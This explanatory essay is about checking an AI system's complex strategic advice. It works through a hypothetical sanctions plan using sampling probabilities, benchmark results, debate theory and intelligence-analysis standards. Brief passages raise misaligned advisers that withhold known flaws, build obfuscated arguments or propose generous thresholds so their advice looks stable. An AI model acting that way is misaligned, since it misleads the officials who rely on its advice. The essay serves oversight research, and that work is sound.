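A government can't test foreign policy advice in repeated trials before acting on it, the way medical researchers can test a new treatment. If the advice comes from an AI system and is too complex for a minister to assess as a whole, the minister's staff can still check the individual claims it rests on. This checking works well for some parts of a recommendation and poorly for others.

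### A recommendation with 60 premises

Suppose a neighbouring state has occupied a border district. An AI system advises the government to ban exports of precision bearings to the neighbour and to freeze the assets of two of its state banks. The system predicts that the neighbour's arms factories will run out of bearings, that the neighbour won't be able to pay smugglers for more, and that it will withdraw within a year.

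Such advice is a strategic synthesis, because it joins many facts, forecasts and judgements into one course of action. This one has 60 premises.

| Kind of premise | Number | Example | What staff can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 30 | The neighbour buys 80 per cent of its bearings from this country and two others | Whether customs records agree |
| Forecasts | 16 | The other two suppliers will join the ban | Whether the estimate is reasonable today |
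| Inferences | 13 | If the arms factories run short, the neighbour will withdraw rather than fight on | Whether specialists find the step plausible |
| Completeness | 1 | The advice leaves out nothing important | Whether a particular omission matters, once somebody thinks of it |

Staff can settle most of the facts in an afternoon each. For a forecast, they can check how often other countries have joined similar bans, and object if the AI system gives a 95 per cent chance when the record supports only about 50. But a well-founded forecast can still turn out wrong. If the 16 forecasts are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of coming true, there is only about a 19 per cent chance that all of them will.

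Some inferences are simple arithmetic, such as dividing the neighbour's currency reserves by its monthly spending on imports. Others concern how a foreign leader will behave under pressure, which no existing record would settle.

The completeness claim is different because it concerns everything the other 59 premises don't cover. Suppose the neighbour supplies 40 per cent of the government's gas and would cut it off in response. If none of the premises covers gas, staff can confirm all 59 and still recommend a disastrous strategy.

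### What 15 checks can find

Suppose the staff have time to check 15 of the 60 premises, chosen at random. What they learn depends on how many false premises it takes to ruin the advice.

If all 60 must hold, and each is independently 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that the whole recommendation holds is

0.99^60 ≈ 0.55

Suppose a recommendation rests on 60 premises, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true, and staff check 15 of them at random. If all 15 prove true, the probability that all 60 are true rises only from about 55 per cent to 0.99^45, or about 64 per cent. If exactly one premise is false, the staff have a 25 per cent chance of checking it.

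Now suppose the advice fails only if at least ten premises are false. If exactly ten are, the chance that all 15 checks miss them is

(50/60) × (49/59) × … × (36/46) ≈ 0.04

so the staff find at least one about 96 per cent of the time.

Both detection figures hold only if checkers recognise every false premise they look at. That is a reasonable assumption for a customs record but not for a judgement about a foreign leader. The table shows the chance that the 15 checks expose at least one false premise if checkers recognise only some of the false premises they look at, each independently of the others.

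| Chance of recognising a false premise | One false premise | Ten false premises |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 25 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 22 per cent |

When advice can hold despite some false premises, staff who reject it at the first error will often reject good advice. If three of the 60 premises are false, the advice still holds, but 15 perfect checks will find at least one of the three about 59 per cent of the time. Staff who find an error therefore need to estimate how many other premises are false.

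A ministry would struggle to check all 60 premises because many of them are too large to check directly. A forecast that two other countries will join a ban, for example, may depend on dozens of claims about their elections, industries and alliances. If each premise needs 60 others to support it, and only one of those 3,600 is false, 15 checks have about a 0.4 per cent chance of finding it.

### False accounts made of true statements

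Even if staff could check every statement, they might miss what the statements imply together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built the MontageLie benchmark to test this. They had a language model split each of 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books into events. They then shuffled the events and had the model retell them as a smooth story in the new order.

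In one illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version includes only events that happened, but it puts Amy's outing with John first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

The researchers measured how well automatic evaluators could tell the true summaries from the false ones when they had the original text, on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and checks each against the source, scored 50.45 using GPT-4o mini. The same model scored 64.23 when it read each summary as a whole, which was the best result for any existing method. The fact-by-fact method reached 65.25 when the researchers added a check on the order of events.

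GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may do much better. A model wrote all the false versions, which mislead only through the order of events. But the fact-by-fact method never considers order, so its near-guessing score isn't mainly due to a weak model. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of 14 models accepted unsupported claims more than 65 per cent of the time after reading only truthful fragments, and that neither a majority vote nor a reviewing judge solved the problem.

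The sanctions advice could mislead in the same way. Suppose it includes the claims that an earlier round of sanctions put the neighbour under pressure and that the neighbour's parliament debated a withdrawal. Both the sanctions and the debate took place, but if the debate came a month before the sanctions, the sanctions can't have caused it.

Staff can catch this if the list includes the order of events as a separate premise. The same goes for any other relation between facts, such as whether two reports describe the same shipment. Once someone suspects a problem, Barnes and Christiano's rule for misleading truths also helps by letting a debater challenge whether a set of claims supports the conclusion.

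To look for omissions, the government can have a separate team list the important considerations before reading the advice. If the advice covers 20 considerations and the team lists 15, with 12 appearing on both lists, the two lists together contain 23. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and the same calculation gives an estimate of 20 × 15/12 = 25 considerations in all. About two would be missing from both lists.

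This estimate is too low if the two lists tend to omit the same items. A second AI system trained on much the same texts as the first would probably overlook the same things.

### Whether strategic arguments are usually stable

How much a few random checks can establish depends on whether a strategic recommendation is usually still right when a few of its premises are wrong. Barnes and Christiano think many important decisions lack arguments small or robust enough to check this way, and they see two options for supervising AI systems that make such decisions. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find grounds for trusting the rules of thumb that models learn from data.

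Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect low sensitivity wherever people reach a conclusion by combining many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and legal argument.

Neither group has counted how many real arguments are stable. Barnes and Christiano base their view largely on their physics debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues support theirs with an example about a majority of drug studies, which is similar to the example with 66 of 99 papers.

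The sanctions advice contains both kinds of argument. Suppose the 30 facts all bear on whether the neighbour depends on imported bearings, and that this claim holds unless ten of them are false. Suppose also that the plan still works if three forecasts fail, but not if four do. The 13 inferences form a chain from the ban to the withdrawal, and each has to hold. The advice needs all four parts, so its sensitivity is the sum of theirs.

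| Part | Premises | Fewest errors that overturn it | Sensitivity (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Forecasts | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Inferences | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole recommendation | 60 | 1 | 21 |

The facts fit Brown-Cohen and colleagues' description, and the inferences fit Barnes and Christiano's. A single false inference is enough to make the plan fail, however strong the evidence about bearings. This suggests the answer depends partly on what the government asks for. An assessment, such as "the neighbour's arms industry is vulnerable", can draw on many separate observations. A plan usually adds a chain of causes and effects, and extra evidence about the first link doesn't support the last one.

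By the same calculation, staff have the best guaranteed chance of finding an error if they use two-thirds of their checks on the inferences and the completeness claim. If they use all 15 checks on facts, they have no chance of finding a broken inference. Busy staff will be tempted to do this because they know how to check facts.

The totals also depend on thresholds that nobody can look up. A different adviser might say that the claim about bearings fails once five of the facts are false, which would double that part's sensitivity from 3 to 6. An AI system could make its advice look stable by proposing generous thresholds, so staff have to assess both the premises and the rule for combining them.

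Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on every piece of its evidence when each piece involves imprecise human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 13 inferences, but it doesn't show how common such arguments are. A government may have to choose among plans that each have a long chain of uncertain steps.

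### Where the analogy with debate weakens

The theory of debate assumes that each leaf has a right answer and that the judge can give it. But many premises of the sanctions advice have no agreed answer. One might be that the sanctions would cause civilians an acceptable amount of hardship. Two well-informed officials can disagree about this without either having made a mistake, so the result of checking the premise depends mainly on who checks it.

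Barnes and Christiano partly avoided this problem by having debaters argue over which of two answers is better, rather than whether a claim is true. Staff can likewise ask whether 70 or 40 per cent is the better estimate of the chance that the suppliers join. This works if there are past cases to compare, but not when the disagreement is about how much civilian hardship a border district is worth.

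Errors in real advice also tend to have common causes. Suppose 20 of the 30 facts come from a trade database that recorded shipments under the wrong country, making all 20 premises false. Fifteen random checks have about a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But staff who look the figures up in the same database will find that all 20 match. To catch the mistake, they need a source that doesn't depend on the database, and one check against such a source may reveal more than 15 checks against the database.

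Common causes of error also undermine the calculation that a recommendation needing all 60 premises has a 55 per cent chance of holding, because it treats the premises as independent. If all the doubt came from one shared source, so that the premises were either all true or all false, the recommendation would have a 99 per cent chance of holding, the same as a single premise. A shared source makes a recommendation less reliable if it can tolerate nine false premises. With independent premises that are each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that ten or more are false is about one in two billion. That chance rises to about one in a hundred if 20 of them rely on the same database, which has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

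Another difference is that the adviser may be honest but mistaken. Barnes and Christiano say they are concerned with harm from misaligned systems rather than incompetent ones. They want to prevent the case where the model knows that a plan will have bad consequences and doesn't say so. An obfuscated argument likewise requires debaters who know that its conclusion is false. If the AI system believes the sanctions will work, and a second system with similar training agrees, neither will say that some step must be wrong.

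An inspection that finds no errors is also more informative when the adviser is honest, because an honest adviser doesn't hide its errors where staff are unlikely to look. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be careful, with 99 per cent of its premises true, or careless, with 90 per cent true. If the advice depends on all 60 premises being true, it has about a 27 per cent chance of being right before any checks. If staff then check 15 premises at random and find no errors, the chance that the adviser is careful rises to about 81 per cent, and the chance that the advice is right rises to about 51 per cent.

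That improvement depends on the adviser being as careful with its forecasts and inferences as with the premises the staff can judge. An AI system with access to customs data may get nearly every fact right and still be poor at predicting what foreign leaders will do.

### Questioning a single adviser

A minister will more often question one AI system than watch two debate. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such questioning justifies accepting a claim. A reviewer asks for details and checks them, and each passed check adds to the evidence for the claim. The reviewer accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out.

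A question counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the AI system replies. For example, suppose the claim is that a conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once, then draws requirements at random and compares the times with the records. If there are 100 requirements and at least one fails, each draw has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding a failure. Asking the AI system to explain its reasoning may suggest what to check next but adds no evidence by itself.

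The method takes many checks. With 100 requirements, a reviewer who carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly needs more than 300 random checks to keep the chance of accepting a false schedule below 5 per cent. The same formula gives 199 checks for the 60 premises of the sanctions advice. Random draws often repeat, so for such a short list it would be quicker to check every premise twice. That takes 120 checks and, if the reviewer's mistakes are independent, misses a single false premise 1 per cent of the time.

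More checks also give the reviewer more chances to reject true advice by mistake. Even if the AI system always answers adequately, the reviewer must make no more than about one mistake in 800 checks to guarantee that true advice passes 80 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that splitting a large check into small ones helps only if the small ones are easier by enough to offset the added chances of error.

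The paper doesn't test the method on people, but it cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could identify some invalid arguments, but their rulings on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

They also report simulations in which one model questions another, though without the prescribed checks. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged, and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. A stronger pair of models did better on the harder test, accepting 74 per cent of correct answers and 37 per cent of wrong ones. Questioning an adviser may therefore do little for a minister who knows too little to judge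 the replies.

The mathematical guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements and cases where the evidence is unavailable, and they point out that checking a quotation against its source doesn't show that the source is right. For the sanctions advice, the guarantees could cover most of the 30 facts and the inferences that are arithmetic.

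### Naming the assumptions that matter most

Intelligence agencies have long had to give leaders judgements that the leaders can't check. After official inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons, the US Congress passed a law requiring someone to be responsible for the quality of analysis. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces the current rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, to that law.

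*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements. When an assumption is essential to an argument or fills an important gap in the information, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. They should also name indicators that would change their judgement and assess plausible alternative explanations.

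In terms of sensitivity, a linchpin is a premise that can overturn the conclusion by itself if it is false. The 13 inferences and the completeness claim make 14 linchpins in the sanctions advice. If the AI system has to name them, the minister knows which 14 of the 60 premises deserve the most attention. The claim that the neighbour would withdraw rather than fight on would be near the top of the list. The entry would state that if this claim is false, the sanctions would cause hardship and achieve nothing.

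The AI system still has to recognise its linchpins and report them honestly. It can't list an assumption it hasn't recognised, such as that the neighbour won't cut off the gas. The requirement to consider alternatives gives analysts another chance to notice it.

ODNI also assigns numerical ranges to probability terms, and its scale shows how misleading a list of confident premises can be. "Almost certain" means 95 to 99 per cent. If a plan depends on 60 independent premises and each is almost certain, the plan has a 5 to 55 per cent chance of holding, which ranges from "almost no chance" to "roughly even chance" on the same scale. A minister who reads "almost certain" 60 times is unlikely to expect this, so the advice should also state a probability for the plan as a whole.

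### Requiring stable arguments

A government could go further and refuse any AI recommendation that a few errors would overturn. The strongest argument for this rule is that such a recommendation depends on a level of accuracy that the staff can't confirm. The table gives the chance that a recommendation holds, assuming its premises are independent.

| Chance that each premise is true | All 60 must hold | Advice fails only if ten or more are false |
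|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 55 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 5 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 93 per cent |

Fifteen checks can't reliably distinguish the top two rows. All 15 pass 86 per cent of the time if the premises are 99 per cent reliable, and 46 per cent of the time if they are 95 per cent reliable. That difference in reliability hardly matters for the stable plan, but it determines whether the government's delicate plan has about an even chance of working or almost none.

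The rule would also encourage an AI system to look for simpler plans. Suppose it finds a second way to force a withdrawal that takes only four inferences, such as refusing to insure the neighbour's oil tankers. If either route would be enough, the sensitivity of the inferences falls from 13 to 4, and that of the whole recommendation from 21 to 12.

However, a second route that also needs 13 inferences would count for nothing under the rule. Someone who could choose which premises are false would need to undermine only one inference in each route, and the sensitivity would stay at 13. But if every inference is independently 99 per cent likely to be true, a second route raises the chance that at least one route works from 88 to 98 per cent. A government that looked only at sensitivity would reject this improvement.

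It would also lose correct advice that depends on several conditions all holding. Suppose a truce requires the consent of five armed groups. An adviser who correctly judges that all five are ready to sign has no stable argument to offer, because the truce fails if any one of them refuses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such losses for the sake of safety when they design debates for training AI systems. Rejecting a true answer does little harm in training, but a government that misses a chance for a truce may not get another. ODNI tells its analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

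How much the government should worry about this depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A plan with a 55 per cent chance of success is worth trying if failure would do less than about 1.2 times as much harm as success would do good, compared with not acting. At 5 per cent, the harm from failure would have to be less than about a twentieth of the benefit. Rejecting the advice isn't necessarily safe either, because leaving the neighbour in the border district may rest on just as many premises that nobody has written down.

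A strict rule therefore makes most sense for actions that the government can't undo. For other actions, the government can require the AI system to name the linchpins. The government can then carry out the plan in stages, so that it sees whether some of the forecasts were right before it makes the largest commitments. In the sanctions case, it could announce the ban on bearings and wait three months before freezing the banks' assets. By then the staff would know whether the other two suppliers had joined.
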